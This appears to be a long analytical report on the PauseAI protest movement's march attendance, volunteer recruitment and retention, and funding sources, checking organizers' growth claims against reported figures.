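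Three hundred is the most believable of these numbers. The organizers had reason to report a larger one, and Miller still used 300 in June, when he was trying to raise money. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer was describing the mood of the day and gave no basis for "thousands," and a march that fills a London street can seem much larger than it is to someone in the middle of it.

Registrations would have been a poor guide to turnout. At one point before the march, PauseAI's event page listed 92 people as going, less than a third of the number who came. Some people sign up late or never, and others probably heard about the march from a different group.

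According to Miller, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new group that focuses on the harms AI is already causing, brought equal numbers to the march. Other groups, including Mad Youth Organise, also took part, so PauseAI brought at most 150 of the 300 marchers. This fits the chapter's other figures, since its 20 regular volunteers and the 100 or so people who come when asked would have supplied most of a contingent that size.

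"We do not agree on everything," Fournes told the crowd outside Google DeepMind, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on the new coalition. He said the marchers' concerns included safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art and human dignity. A coalition like this draws a bigger crowd and makes for better photographs, but someone who came to defend illustrators' jobs isn't necessarily a supporter of PauseAI.

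PauseAI UK's march of 21 November went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. CiudadCCS put the crowd at about a thousand, most of them young, but didn't say who had counted. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), written two weeks later for the website Auton AI News about a different protest, gives the same number, also without naming who counted. It includes PauseAI's description of the march as its largest rally to date. Both reports may rely on a single estimate by the organizers, so they don't confirm each other. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 700 to 1,300.

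Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organized the 5 December protest that Mills covered. It is easy to mistake for one of PauseAI's because it followed the same route as the November march and had the same name, March Against the Machines, as the one in February. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026), a report by an Italian news agency, put the crowd in the hundreds, as Mills did. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug had shared the February march, but then each led one of their own within two weeks of each other. PauseAI's growth is therefore better measured by comparing the thousand people in November with its own 150 in February than with the whole February crowd of 300.

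### Testing the claim that attendance doubles every seven months

In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, published in June 2026, Miller wrote that attendance at the chapter's protests had doubled about every seven months since it began. He called the growth "(very) roughly exponential."

The November march is a test of his claim because it came after he made it. It took place a little under nine months after the February march, enough time for one and a quarter doublings. At that rate, a crowd of 300 should have grown to about 710, and PauseAI's own 150 to about 355.

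| Starting figure, February 2026 | Forecast for 21 November | Reported | Doubling time this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (everyone on the march) | About 710 | About 1,000 | 5 months |
| 150 (PauseAI's half) | About 355 | About 1,000 | A little over 3 months |

Attendance therefore grew faster than Miller had claimed, whichever starting figure is used. It also exceeded his plan to make the next protest at least twice as large as February's. If only 700 people came in November, the seven-month rate fits the total attendance almost exactly, but PauseAI's own turnout would still have more than quadrupled.

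However, this doesn't show that attendance follows a curve. The alarm of September came between the two marches, and Miller described it as a break. He told Foot that the chapter had grown "pretty steadily" for three years, and that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed." A steady trend and one large jump can produce the same attendance in November, but they lead to very different forecasts. If September was a jump, attendance could now stay at around a thousand, or fall as news coverage turns to other subjects.

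Earlier figures don't settle how fast attendance has grown. The first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, consisted of Miller and one other campaigner, Alistair Stewart. If two people came in May 2023 and attendance doubled every seven months, the November 2026 march should have drawn 128. To get from two people to a thousand in that time, attendance had to double every 4.7 months. But this result is sensitive to the small starting number. If four people had come to the first protest, the doubling time would be 5.3 months.

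The middle of the series has a similar problem. By June 2025, the chapter's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, and about 300 marched the following February, so turnout doubled about every three and a half months. Counting only PauseAI's half of the marchers, it doubled about every five and a half. Miller's estimate of seven months is slower than all of these, perhaps because he fitted a line through many protests, including small ones, whereas these calculations use only the largest. If so, his method is more careful, but the November march, as a record, isn't quite the right test of his estimate.

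Miller thinks growth should continue because the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve. As AI improves, more people cross their threshold, and some of them come to protests. This is plausible, and it loosely fits September, when people joined after reports of AI agents hacking companies. But a bell curve doesn't produce steady doubling for long, because percentage growth is fastest among the few who are easiest to worry and slows as the campaign reaches the middle of the population. Worried people also have to hear about a march, be free that day and think it's worth going.

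### How long it would take to reach a million

The British chapter hopes one day to bring a million people to Westminster. Growing from a thousand people to a million takes about ten doublings. If each doubling took seven months, the march would take place 70 months later, in September 2032. Starting from the 300 people of February 2026 gives almost the same date, December 2032.

If attendance doubled every seven months, the November crowd would grow to about 35,000 people in three years, the longest that PauseAI's leaders allow for reaching critical mass. That would be a big demonstration by most standards, but far short of a million. If attendance kept doubling every five months, as it did between the two London marches, it would reach a million around January 2031. Two marches are far too few to justify assuming that rate for four years.

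Miller doesn't expect to get there by doubling alone. In his scenario, protests keep growing until a serious but survivable AI disaster frightens millions of people at once. PauseAI UK then announces a march, and its volunteers spread the sign-up page. The chapter's size before the disaster determines how many people are ready to book the stewards, answer the emails and talk to the newcomers. The chapter had a small rehearsal for this in September. It had about 20 regular volunteers in June, and by November it had brought out roughly 50 marchers for each of them.

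The review describes another route, in which the chapter has 10,000 highly dedicated volunteers who lobby on every decision about AI, without ever becoming a mass movement. That is 500 times the number of regulars it had in June, or about nine doublings. If volunteers multiplied as fast as Miller says protesters do, the chapter would reach 10,000 in the autumn of 2031. It will probably take longer, because it's much easier to persuade somebody to come to one march than to give up several hours every month.

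## How volunteers are recruited, trained and kept

Volunteers usually work up to giving several hours every month. At PauseAI, a newcomer usually fills in a form, talks to a current volunteer, does a small task, and then joins a local group or an online team. Some later attend a training conference, and a few go on to lead a group. People presumably drop out at every step, but PauseAI hasn't published how many.

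One volunteer described how he got involved in a comment under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. He was a software developer who began to worry about AI in 2025 after listening to podcasts, but he did nothing about it until January 2026, when he found a video of a talk from PauseAI's first training conference. He joined the Discord server, got a friendly welcome and went to online meetups. In February he traveled to the second conference, in Brussels, where he met people with the same worry in person for the first time. He quit his job and has volunteered full time since March.

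Two months is unusually fast, and few people can afford to give up a salary. But he went through most of the steps PauseAI has set up for everyone.

### From the form to a first conversation

PauseAI asks very little of people when they sign up. In February 2026, it suggested tasks for people with five minutes (sharing posts), an hour (handing out flyers or writing letters), five hours (going to a protest or meeting a politician) or five days a week (working on strategy). After signing up, newcomers could go to an online welcome meeting or a local social event, or pick an action from a list and start right away.

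In 2025, according to PauseAI, an automated message alerted its onboarding team to each new volunteer, and a team member invited that person to a one-on-one call. On the call, the team member asked the volunteer to help an existing local group, start one, or join a team. By February 2026, the onboarding team was holding a group welcome call every two weeks, and its members might also hold one-on-one calls.

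The number of applicants probably explains the change. With about 200 applications a month, a half-hour call with each person would take 100 hours. PauseAI asks onboarding volunteers for two to five hours a week, so these calls would take up all the time of between five and twelve volunteers. A group call needs only one host, but if every applicant came, each call would have about 90 newcomers, too many for anyone to find out what each of them can do.

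Older protest groups put a lot of weight on contacting applicants quickly. Extinction Rebellion UK's *New Applicants*, a guide for the climate group's recruiters, advises contacting people within 24 hours of their application, preferably by phone, because after that they start to "cool." Under the group's *Welcome and Onboarding steps*, recruiters first send a message saying when they will be in touch. For sensitive roles, they also check whether someone they know can vouch for the applicant. The advice to act quickly is plausible, since people often volunteer on impulse, but it is practitioners' advice rather than a measured effect.

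An American who had once volunteered for PauseAI applied to start a local chapter, and only later realized that the application had gone to PauseAI US, a separate organization. More than a month later, the applicant had still not received an answer. "I am feeling activated and motivated," the applicant wrote, "and right now, my energy is mostly being wasted." While waiting, the applicant set up a coffee meetup for worried locals. A less determined person might well have given up, and neither organization would have known it had lost a volunteer.

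PauseAI has trouble answering everyone too. Fournes has publicly promised a would-be volunteer that the organization would "try to come back to you ASAP." One case and one promise don't show how common long waits are. A group could easily find out by recording the dates of each application and its first reply.

### The first task

In its early days PauseAI had more people than jobs to give them. *Help the largest AI activist group grow*, its fundraising page for local organizers that dates from about 2024, listed roughly 2,000 members and 100 registered volunteers. One donor guessed in the comments that the "members" were Discord accounts. Around the same time, PauseAI had a team to make it easy for new members to take action, but had put it "on ice."

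In a 2025 overview of AI safety groups that people could join, Ben and Severin, two PauseAI volunteers, described online sessions where people emailed members of parliament together. They also ran practice conversations, in which newcomers explained the danger of AI to someone playing a skeptic or a stranger. Both formats suit beginners because they offer company and let them make their first mistakes in private. Ben and Severin rated PauseAI the best equipped of the groups they looked at to absorb new members, though they were running part of its program themselves.

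Activoice, which PauseAI adopted in early 2026, makes the first task much shorter. According to Activoice's *Getting Started*, the software matches supporters with their local representatives and uses AI to write a personalized message to each one. Each chapter keeps its own list of politicians to target. PauseAI's leaders say a supporter can send an email in under a minute, whereas the co-founder of PauseAI Australia needed about six hours for a first attempt.

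Emails that take less effort to send may also have less influence on politicians. PauseAI's leaders argue in their essay that politicians pay little attention to the prose of such messages, but are impressed when many constituents care enough to find out whom to write to and think about what to say. Activoice does both for the sender. Staff who recognized the tool's emails could reasonably discount them, as many offices already do with form letters. The emails may be more useful to PauseAI for finding people who will do a little, so that an organizer can ask them to do more.

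The first participation figures PauseAI has published, which come from the Activoice software, count emails rather than senders. If the software's records identify individuals, PauseAI could calculate what share of the people who wrote to politicians in February also took part in its next campaign, on jobs. That share would roughly measure retention among its least active supporters.

PauseAI UK built a tool called Catalyse for people who want to do more than send emails. It lists projects, such as a local event, a piece of research or a visit to a politician, and divides them into defined tasks. Volunteers claim tasks that suit their location, skills and free time, and log their progress. Someone who helps with one event can later run another and recruit people for it. The chapter had only recently launched Catalyse when Miller wrote in *One Year of PauseAI UK*, in June 2026, that the platform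 was already making it easier to get new and existing volunteers working. PauseAI Global was then considering it for the whole federation.

With a written list of tasks, newcomers don't have to wait for a busy organizer to think of something for them to do, and when a volunteer stops halfway, the next person can see what remains. Someone still has to call volunteers who go quiet to find out whether they are on holiday or have become discouraged.

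PauseAI Global offers regular work through its online teams. In February 2026 PauseAI advertised five roles in onboarding, communications and software, each for two to five hours a week over three months. A fixed term is easier to agree to than an open-ended commitment, and gives both sides a natural time to discuss whether to continue. Applicants for four of the five roles had to email the same person, Irina, presumably Irina Tavera, now the Organizing Director. If she had fallen behind, recruitment for most of the teams would have stalled.

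### Stipends and microgrants

PauseAI funds some volunteers' ideas through microgrants, which are small sums for one-off events and projects. According to its newsletter, the grants cover expenses such as printing flyers. In February 2026, PauseAI said that a team of volunteers handled the applications and monitored the projects. A microgrant lets a newcomer lead something small before taking on a group.

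Stipends are for volunteers who already give regular time. PauseAI offers €2,100 a year for an average of eight hours a week, or about €5 an hour. The stipend also has to cover travel and materials, because PauseAI can't legally reimburse expenses separately. US citizens and residents aren't eligible.

In a December fundraising appeal, PauseAI wrote that €175 a month lets someone who could only spare a few hours on weekends give the work substantial time. That seems optimistic, since a stipend of €5 an hour won't replace many people's wages. It's more likely to keep a committed volunteer from losing money or let a student drop a few shifts. PauseAI sought funding for at least ten stipends in 2026 and mentioned hundreds of volunteers in its newsletter, so only a few percent of them could receive one.

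The conditions attached to PauseAI's stipends may matter as much as the amount. Under the fuller rules on a preview version of its website, PauseAI pays stipends for six months at a time, and recipients meet every month with the Organizing Director or their national director to discuss progress. Few other volunteers can count on regular attention from someone senior. The rules also favor people who have already contributed consistently, so if stipend holders stay longer than others, it may be because PauseAI chose people who were going to stay anyway.

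### PauseCon

The 60 or so volunteers at the first PauseCon, in London in June 2025, spent a few days training in advocacy and organizing. They also learned about the technical side of regulating AI, made social media posts, handed out flyers and held a protest. The speakers included the science communicator Rob Miles and Connor Leahy, whose recorded talk later brought in the software developer.

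Some volunteers arrived having already met politicians, organized a protest and run a small group for half a year, while others felt awkward talking to their families about AI. An afternoon of flyering with someone experienced probably helped the second group more than any lecture.

The Brussels PauseCon, in February 2026, had two days of workshops, followed by a public conference in the European Parliament. PauseAI's leaders list what participants did in the following weeks:

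- Some founded PauseAI Belgium.
- Others launched what PauseAI calls the largest AI safety events held in Czechia that year.
- A group of volunteer lawyers began looking into whether they could sue governments for neglecting the risks of AI.
- PauseAI Germany gained another full-time organizer.

Miller said several participants also met their own members of the European Parliament. The software developer quit his job after the same event. He may be the new organizer in Germany, but he didn't name his country.

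The London event had similar effects. Miller says it gave PauseAI Germany the renewed purpose that led to its professors' statement. One participant, Didier Coeurnelle, later proposed and paid for the Brussels conference.

This is a respectable result for two long weekends, but it is hard to tell how much of it the training caused. People who cross Europe for a workshop on organizing are already among the most committed, and some would have founded a chapter or met a politician anyway. The list also includes only successes, and PauseAI hasn't reported how many of the eighty attendees were still active by the autumn. Comparing attendees with people who applied but couldn't come would be a better test, if PauseAI has kept a record of those applicants.

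PauseAI's leaders say their first team retreat produced no clear results, and that they now decide what an event should achieve before designing it.

PauseAI US trains people separately from PauseAI. It scheduled its own PauseCon in Washington for 11–14 April 2026, with lessons in grassroots lobbying and meetings with elected officials. In a comment on the PauseAI leaders' essay, a staff member wrote that the US group's top priority was getting volunteers across the country to meet congressional staff in their home districts. Its training is therefore closely tied to lobbying, whereas PauseAI prepares people for many kinds of work in many political systems.

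### Organizers who train organizers

PauseAI plans to grow by having each organizer train new ones, which its leaders call recursive organizing. Chapter leaders are supposed to teach people to do the work instead of doing it for them, and to help the best of them become leaders too. PauseAI's leaders cite Ella Baker, who built parts of the American civil rights movement this way.

Fournes followed a similar path. In 2024, before he ran the organization, he was the volunteer in charge of onboarding, according to a preview version of PauseAI's website. The current leader of the Spanish chapter joined in 2025 and attended the Brussels PauseCon. The Australian co-founder kept going after a first meeting with a politician's staffer that left them "confused and demoralised." Newcomers in Australia who don't feel up to such a meeting can now have another volunteer go for them.

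The method is attractive because it can multiply the number of organizers. If every organizer trains one more each year and nobody leaves, 20 organizers become 40 after a year and 160 after three. But organizers do leave. If they stay for eighteen months on average, each has to train one lasting replacement in that time to keep the number steady, and two to double it. A chapter that trains many people but loses most of them within months will stay the same size or shrink.

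Teaching also takes time from the campaign. An organizer with three free hours a week can spend them arranging the next protest or helping someone else learn to arrange it. The protest has a date, so it tends to come first. PauseAI's leaders also recognize that the training could get worse as it passes from one generation to the next. They try to prevent this with approved materials and regular calls between chapter leaders.

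The method hasn't caught up with demand. Some chapters could cope with the newcomers arriving in mid-2026, but the federation as a whole couldn't. In September, when public alarm was at its height, Fournes wrote, "We are capacity constrained and need your help." Money alone wouldn't have solved this quickly, because anyone hired in October would have been too late to welcome the people who applied in September. Gates, who used to work full time in grassroots advocacy, points out that it takes time to move money and to turn it into results.

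Staff probably do make a difference over a longer period. Miller estimated that, with its present staff and funding, PauseAI UK had a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms the world. With ten staff, he put the chance at about 50%. He counted anyone who gives five hours a month, including time at events, as dedicated. These are one organizer's guesses, made while he was raising money, but they show that he thinks the chapter's growth is limited by how many volunteers it can look after.

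### Research on joining and staying

PauseAI's leaders cite three studies of other movements to support their method. All three are relevant, but they offer more evidence about why people join or turn up than about why they stay.

Doug McAdam's *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) is about Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign that brought mostly white students from the northern United States to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach. Three participants were murdered as it began. McAdam found the original application forms and compared 720 people who went with 239, about a quarter of the total, who withdrew beforehand.

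Those who went and those who did not both believed strongly in the cause. The ones who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to other participants. This suggests that a PauseAI applicant who knows nobody in the movement is at risk of dropping out, even if they are very worried about AI.

McAdam's study is a good guide to the gap between filling in a form and doing a first task. It doesn't measure how long people remain active afterward, and handing out flyers in Leeds is a much smaller step than spending the summer of 1964 in Mississippi. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, Miller writes that a large fraction of the chapter's members have never been involved in grassroots advocacy. He sees that as a strength because it makes the group appealing to ordinary people. But in McAdam's data, prior experience was one of the differences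 between the applicants who went and those who didn't, so PauseAI UK has to do more to make up for its members' inexperience through training and friendship.

*Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), by David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson, uses their own research and earlier studies of religious and political groups to examine how people first join a movement. In Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement that recruited energetically in the United States, about four fifths of the members they examined had joined through someone they already knew. Hare Krishna, the main exception, recruited mostly strangers in public places. Snow and his colleagues linked this to the group's demand that members cut their outside ties.

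These figures describe people who joined, but don't show how many invited friends declined or how long the recruits stayed. Someone who joins with a friend may find it harder to drift away, but friends can also leave together. If a popular member of a small group quits, several others may follow.

PauseAI's recruitment differs considerably from the pattern in this study, since many newcomers arrive as strangers through a website. Miller describes the chapter's search-engine ranking and well-known name as crucial assets because they bring in people automatically as concern about AI grows. The software developer came because of a video and didn't meet anyone in person until he had already joined. For people like him, the welcome call, the social event and PauseCon have to create the ties that recruits in other movements already had.

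Hahrie Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) comes closest to addressing why volunteers stay. Han studied local chapters of two national associations, one environmental and one of doctors. She paired chapters that kept many people active with similar ones that didn't, and also ran field experiments. Some of the weaker chapters depended on "lone wolves," a few dedicated people who did nearly everything themselves. The strongest chapters asked many people for quick actions, but they also gave volunteers real responsibility, had them work together, and coached them.

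By this standard PauseAI UK was close to a lone-wolf chapter in mid-2025, when Miller ran it largely alone. Activoice helps with the quick actions, and Catalyse and PauseCon are attempts at the rest. Han's evidence supports doing both, but it is weaker as proof that coaching makes people stay. A chapter with unusually committed members will also find it easier to hand out responsibility, and a chapter can have high engagement while individual members come and go.

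PauseAI's leaders write that people recruited through their method tend to stay, because they are put in charge of tasks with clear limits and leave meetings more capable and better connected. This explanation fits Han's findings well, but the claim goes further than the research, and the leaders give no figure for how many people stay.

### Discouragement and exhaustion

Most public accounts of volunteering for PauseAI come from people who stayed, so they contain little about why others leave. Those who stayed do mention several things that could wear a person down.

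One difficulty is not knowing whether the work does any good. The Australian co-founder who had the bad first meeting felt unsuited to advocacy in temperament and skill, and found its results much vaguer than those of a day job in IT automation. They carried on because so few others were doing the work. That is a good reason to start, but it could make it hard to take a break.

Giving one person too much work is a more obvious problem. PauseAI UK's protest in February 2025 was unusually small, and Miller explained that he had been busy and had put far less effort into it than usual. He wrote that attendance is always strongly correlated with the work spent on organizing. If so, a protest can shrink because its organizer is exhausted, even if supporters are still interested.

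Emergencies make it harder to keep volunteers. In a September 2026 post titled *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes urged people who work on AI safety to call in favors and work overtime, saying the chance to act would last days, not months. This was understandable when journalists and politicians were suddenly willing to listen. But a movement can make such appeals only occasionally, because volunteers who hear them every few months will either stop believing them or wear themselves out. The chance they are working for may also come later than anyone expected.

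Uncertainty about money affects volunteers too. When PauseAI announced in mid-2026 that it was running out of funds, a commenter asked how it was informing the volunteers who relied on its central staff. Fournes replied that the announcement was part of being open with them, but that he was careful not to demotivate them by worrying them more than necessary. This balance is hard because a volunteer about to give up a job, as the software developer did, would want to know the worst case.

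### What turnover does to a group's size

PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI do not appear to have published volunteer retention rates. The British chapter counted its volunteers at one point in time, but nobody has reported how many of them were already active a year earlier.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. If a group gains the same number of active volunteers every month and loses a constant share of those it has, it grows until departures equal arrivals. It then levels off at

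**monthly recruits ÷ monthly share who leave**

Suppose, using invented figures, that a group gets 200 applicants a month, 20% of them become active, and 8% of active volunteers leave each month. The group would gain 40 recruits a month and level off at 500 active volunteers, because 8% of 500 is 40. Starting from zero, it would have about 316 after a year, and its growth would keep slowing even though just as many people were joining.

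A loss of 8% a month sounds modest. But only 37% of the volunteers active today would still be active in a year, and once the group reached 500 it would have to replace 480 people a year to stay there. Halving the departures to 4% a month would raise the one-year figure to 61% and double the ceiling to 1,000. Doubling the share of applicants who become active would have the same effect on the ceiling, but it would work much faster:

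| Illustration, starting from zero | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of applicants become active, 8% leave monthly | 316 | 432 | 475 | 500 |
| 20% become active, 4% leave monthly | 387 | 625 | 770 | 1,000 |
| 40% become active, 8% leave monthly | 632 | 865 | 950 | 1,000 |

PauseAI hopes to reach critical mass in two to three years. On these numbers, it would gain more volunteers in that time by answering applications quickly and giving people a good first task than by persuading existing volunteers to stay longer. But fewer departures would leave the group with more volunteers who have a year or two of experience, the people who can run a chapter or train others. They would also halve the recruiting needed to keep the group at 1,000.

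The rates in the example may be too optimistic. Five hundred active volunteers would be an average of about 33 for each of fifteen national groups, but PauseAI UK, one of the strongest, has about 20 regulars. Fewer than one applicant in five may become active, or more than 8% of volunteers may leave each month. Or applications may have reached 200 a month too recently for the number of active volunteers to have grown to 500.

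The calculation also assumes that recruitment stays constant. Recursive organizing is meant to change that by having every organizer recruit and train new people. If it works, recruitment grows with the group, and the ceiling rises too. For now, a shortage of organizers limits how many people a group can welcome each month, so extra applicants add little.

PauseAI could measure its retention fairly easily by counting how many of the people who started a three-month role or claimed a task on Catalyse in a given month were still active six months later. It should also record whether each person came through a friend, a protest or the website, to find out whether strangers leave sooner. The people who first volunteered in September 2026 would be a good group to follow, and PauseAI should be able to count how many remain by March 2027.

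## Who pays for the groups

Keeping volunteers takes organizers, and full-time organizers need an income. PauseAI's leaders said in mid-2026 that the organization had run since 2023 on less than $600,000 in total. That is under $200,000 a year for a network in more than fifteen countries. PauseAI US, which works in only one country, was planning to spend nearly $300,000 a year by late 2024.

The groups publish appeals and budgets more readily than accounts, so the table mixes income, spending and plans.

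| Organization | Money | Period | Paid staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | Under $600,000 spent in total | 2023 to mid-2026 | Three executives and several country organizers by mid-2026 |
| PauseAI UK | Costs of about £100,000 a year | Mid-2026 | A director and a deputy director |
| PauseAI France | Not in PauseAI's mid-2026 account | – | Some; number not stated |
| PauseAI Germany | No donations or dues | 2025 | Not stated |
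| PauseAI US | Revenue of $288,319 | 2024 | Three in November 2024 |

Salaries are the main cost. In a November appeal, PauseAI US (2024) listed $260,000 a year for salaries, up to $15,000 for events, and about $24,000 for bookkeeping, insurance, software and similar costs. At that rate, its 2024 revenue would have lasted just under a year.

PauseAI Global's total is harder to establish. An online aggregator of funding data lists it as having raised €715,000, or roughly $800,000, by the end of 2025. This could be consistent with spending of under $600,000 if some of the money was still unspent. But in June 2026 PauseAI had only about four months of money left, or $100,000 on its minimum budget, which leaves another $100,000 or so unexplained. Exchange rates and grants that donors had promised but not yet paid might account for some of it.

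The foundation's first accounts, covering February 2024 to December 2025, should settle the question. PauseAI committed to publishing an annual report within six months of the period's end.

### From volunteers to salaries

PauseAI once needed little money to keep going. In an older roadmap, probably from 2024, it explained that almost everyone worked for free and that it had about €90,000 in the bank. It had put more than €40,000 into microgrants. Although PauseAI protests outside Google's AI laboratory, it also had a Google grant of $10,000 a month in advertising.

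By mid-2026, PauseAI Global needed $300,000 a year just to retain its executives and keep operating. At that rate, €90,000 lasts about four months. Hiring employees made the organization more capable but also committed it to a monthly payroll.

PauseAI's leaders offered donors three budgets:

| Annual budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The executive team and two PauseCons a year at their present size |
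| About $1 million | Directors of operations, policy and fundraising, two regional organizers, larger PauseCons, money for new and existing chapters, and new chapters in Asia |
| About $3.5 million | Five regional organizers instead of two, public affairs staff in places such as the UK and the EU, a content team, a chief of staff, paid publicity, and about ten times as much for chapters |

The smallest budget is 50% larger than PauseAI's average yearly spending. The middle one would mostly pay for staff, including a fundraising director, so that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing," and a policy director. The earlier roadmap also proposed hiring a policy director if PauseAI raised €600,000.

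The largest budget would be more than 17 times the average of the first three years. Growing that fast carries a risk that a commenter raised under PauseAI US's 2024 appeal. If a group hires many people and loses its funding a year later, the cuts probably do more harm than slower growth would have done. The commenter therefore leaned toward growing slowly and keeping enough money in reserve to operate for longer. Holly Elmore replied that PauseAI US could shrink to one person earning enough to live in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of the startup work would survive.

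PauseAI Global has not had the choice between growing and saving. Its money was due to run out in October 2026, and the donation it announced in the summer should have extended that to about December. It doesn't appear to have announced a grant that would last much longer. On 25 November, Gates was still writing that grassroots groups needed money within weeks, not months.

### The largest donors

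PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The institute says Buterin has no role in its decisions. It also refuses money from Big Tech and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, whose offices the movement pickets.

The Future of Life Institute can keep giving even when its income falls short of its spending. In 2025 it did little fundraising and covered the gap from funds that work like an endowment. It is probably PauseAI's steadiest source of funding, but PauseAI would be in serious trouble if the institute's priorities changed.

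Foundations usually want to give to an organization with charitable status, and that status can restrict political work. Before PauseAI US had its own, it used the status of Manifund, a funding platform, paying it 5% of its income. As a charity, PauseAI US can spend only about a fifth of its budget on lobbying, so it applied to set up a second body, the PauseAI US Action Fund, which could lobby without that limit. PauseAI Global has charitable status in the Netherlands, which makes donations tax-deductible there. PauseAI UK is not a registered charity because it engages in political activity.

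Grants can also stop at short notice. PauseAI US had received several small early grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2024 Elmore expected more from the fund's main round and got nothing. PauseAI US then had only enough money to last until the end of the year.

Greg Colbourn filled most of the gap by giving a bitcoin, worth $90,000 at the time. He wrote, "There's no point being rich when the world ends." PauseAI US later reported that the fundraiser had raised $100,000, more than a third of what the group needed for 2025. If that total includes the bitcoin, which Colbourn also gave through Manifund, he contributed about 90% of it.

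A rich individual can decide in days without requiring a long application. But the money depends on one person's fortune, and Colbourn's was partly in bitcoin. In *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*, Colbourn also tried to bring together donors who could each give $100,000 or more. They would evaluate projects together, and any of them could pull out after seeing what the others thought. That freedom makes it easier for donors to join, but harder for a group to count on their money when hiring. A reader later asked whether Colbourn had gone ahead with the idea, so if the circle ever met, it wasn't widely publicized.

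### Dues and small donations

Members who pay dues ask for less than a foundation does, and they rarely all leave at once, but their dues bring in little money. If a hundred members of the French chapter each paid €10 a month, they would raise €12,000 a year, which is less than one full-time salary at the French minimum wage. The chapter has several hundred people's work to organize and pays its own staff, so it must either charge much more or have other income.

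Few people have made small donations so far. On one fundraising page, nine people had given PauseAI US a total of $6,375, an average of about $700 each. The group wanted $10,000 for software that helps supporters call their representatives.

PauseAI Global would need 2,500 people giving $10 a month to cover its smallest budget. That was unrealistic in 2025, when it reported about 600 members. It looks more plausible after September 2026, since one in eight of 20,000 new sign-ups would be enough, but most people who sign a petition in a frightening week never set up a monthly payment. If PauseAI could persuade enough of them to do so, it would have income that no single donor could withdraw.

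### When the British chapter lost its central funding

PauseAI Global was to stop funding PauseAI UK in June 2026. Under the new federation, the central organization gives new chapters some starting money, then expects them to become legal entities with their own donors.

The change gives chapters more independence, and it came when PauseAI Global badly needed to save money. The British chapter's £100,000 a year (roughly $130,000) is equal to more than 40% of the central organization's minimum budget.

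In early June, a few weeks before the deadline, Joseph Miller wrote that the chapter had raised about £5,000 since publishing its appeal. In a separate request for core funding, PauseAI UK reported receiving about £13,000 from individual donors and members in two months. It had enough money to last around three months if it kept spending to a minimum.

This was a good start, since £13,000 every two months would come to £78,000 a year, more than three quarters of the chapter's costs. But first appeals go to the people most likely to give, and many of them won't give again two months later. The chapter was also asking for money on the same forums as PauseAI Global, in the same months, so donors with limited money had to choose between them.

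If everyone on the November march had given £8.50 a month, they would have covered the chapter's costs. This suggests that the chapter could fund itself through small donations if it turned a good share of its marchers into regular donors. Doing so would also make it less dependent on donors who want to stay anonymous.

A large fraction of the money available to PauseAI UK comes only on condition that the donor stays publicly anonymous. The group gives several innocent reasons for this. Some donors may work at AI companies and fear retaliation. Others may support political candidates and not want the industry's political committees to target them, or may fund think tanks that don't want to be associated with protesters.

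But secrecy makes it easier to suspect that somebody is using the movement. An investor who had bet against AI companies might pay for protests to push their shares down, or one company might pay for protests against a rival. The chapter therefore asks people who give more than £1,000 for a name, an email address and a country of residence, and checks whether they are under sanctions or notorious. Donors who give more than £10,000 must also explain where the money came from, whether they are acting for anybody else, and whether they have major financial interests in AI.

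The chapter's board then decides whether to accept the gift. Its four members are Miller, the PauseAI founder Joep Meindertsma, the futurist David Wood and the AI researcher Jonathan Bostock. Miller is the only one PauseAI has ever paid. The board applies the same checks to advisers who steer other people's donations, since an adviser with many rich clients can matter more than any single client.

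These are reasonable rules for a small group, and stricter than the law requires for most of the sums involved. Still, outsiders have to trust a board made up entirely of long-standing supporters, one of whom draws a salary from the donations the board approves. An independent reviewer who could see the names without publishing them would help. PauseAI Global is more open, and its donation page directs readers to a list of donors and the amounts they gave.

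### Why some funders stay away

AI safety as a whole isn't short of money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research group Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders in the field. That grant is at least 60 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years.

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In 2024, Elmore told potential donors that "Open Phil will not fund us for political reasons." Elmore didn't give the reasons, and the foundation doesn't appear to have given its own account. One possible reason is that a foundation that wants its researchers to advise governments and work with AI companies might not want to be associated with a protest outside those companies' offices.

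One theory about the Survival and Flourishing Fund's refusal was that Tallinn's early investments in DeepMind and Anthropic had influenced it. Several commenters under the 2024 appeal wondered whether funders with shares in AI companies would pay for a campaign to stop those companies. Elmore suggested that the people who choose the fund's grants may be more biased toward the industry than they realize. Another commenter, who seemed to know the fund well, said Tallinn generally doesn't vote on its grants and doubted that his investments explained the refusal.

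A weakness of the theory is that money connected to an AI investor does reach the campaign for a pause. The same fund had already given PauseAI US several smaller grants, and Tallinn has sat on the board of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, since it was founded, though neither fact rules out bias.

Other doubts were about the work itself. One commenter worried that public advocacy could make AI a partisan issue and asked how the group would avoid that. Elmore answered that PauseAI US is bipartisan and that a harder political climate is a reason to stay and argue. By then the group's organizing director, Felix De Simone, had spoken to 16 congressional offices from both parties. Another potential donor asked what the group's lobbying added to that of better-connected organizations. Elmore replied that the group's authority comes from its grassroots support, and that a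 blunt demand for a pause makes more modest proposals look reasonable. Both answers are plausible, but donors in 2024 had little evidence for either.

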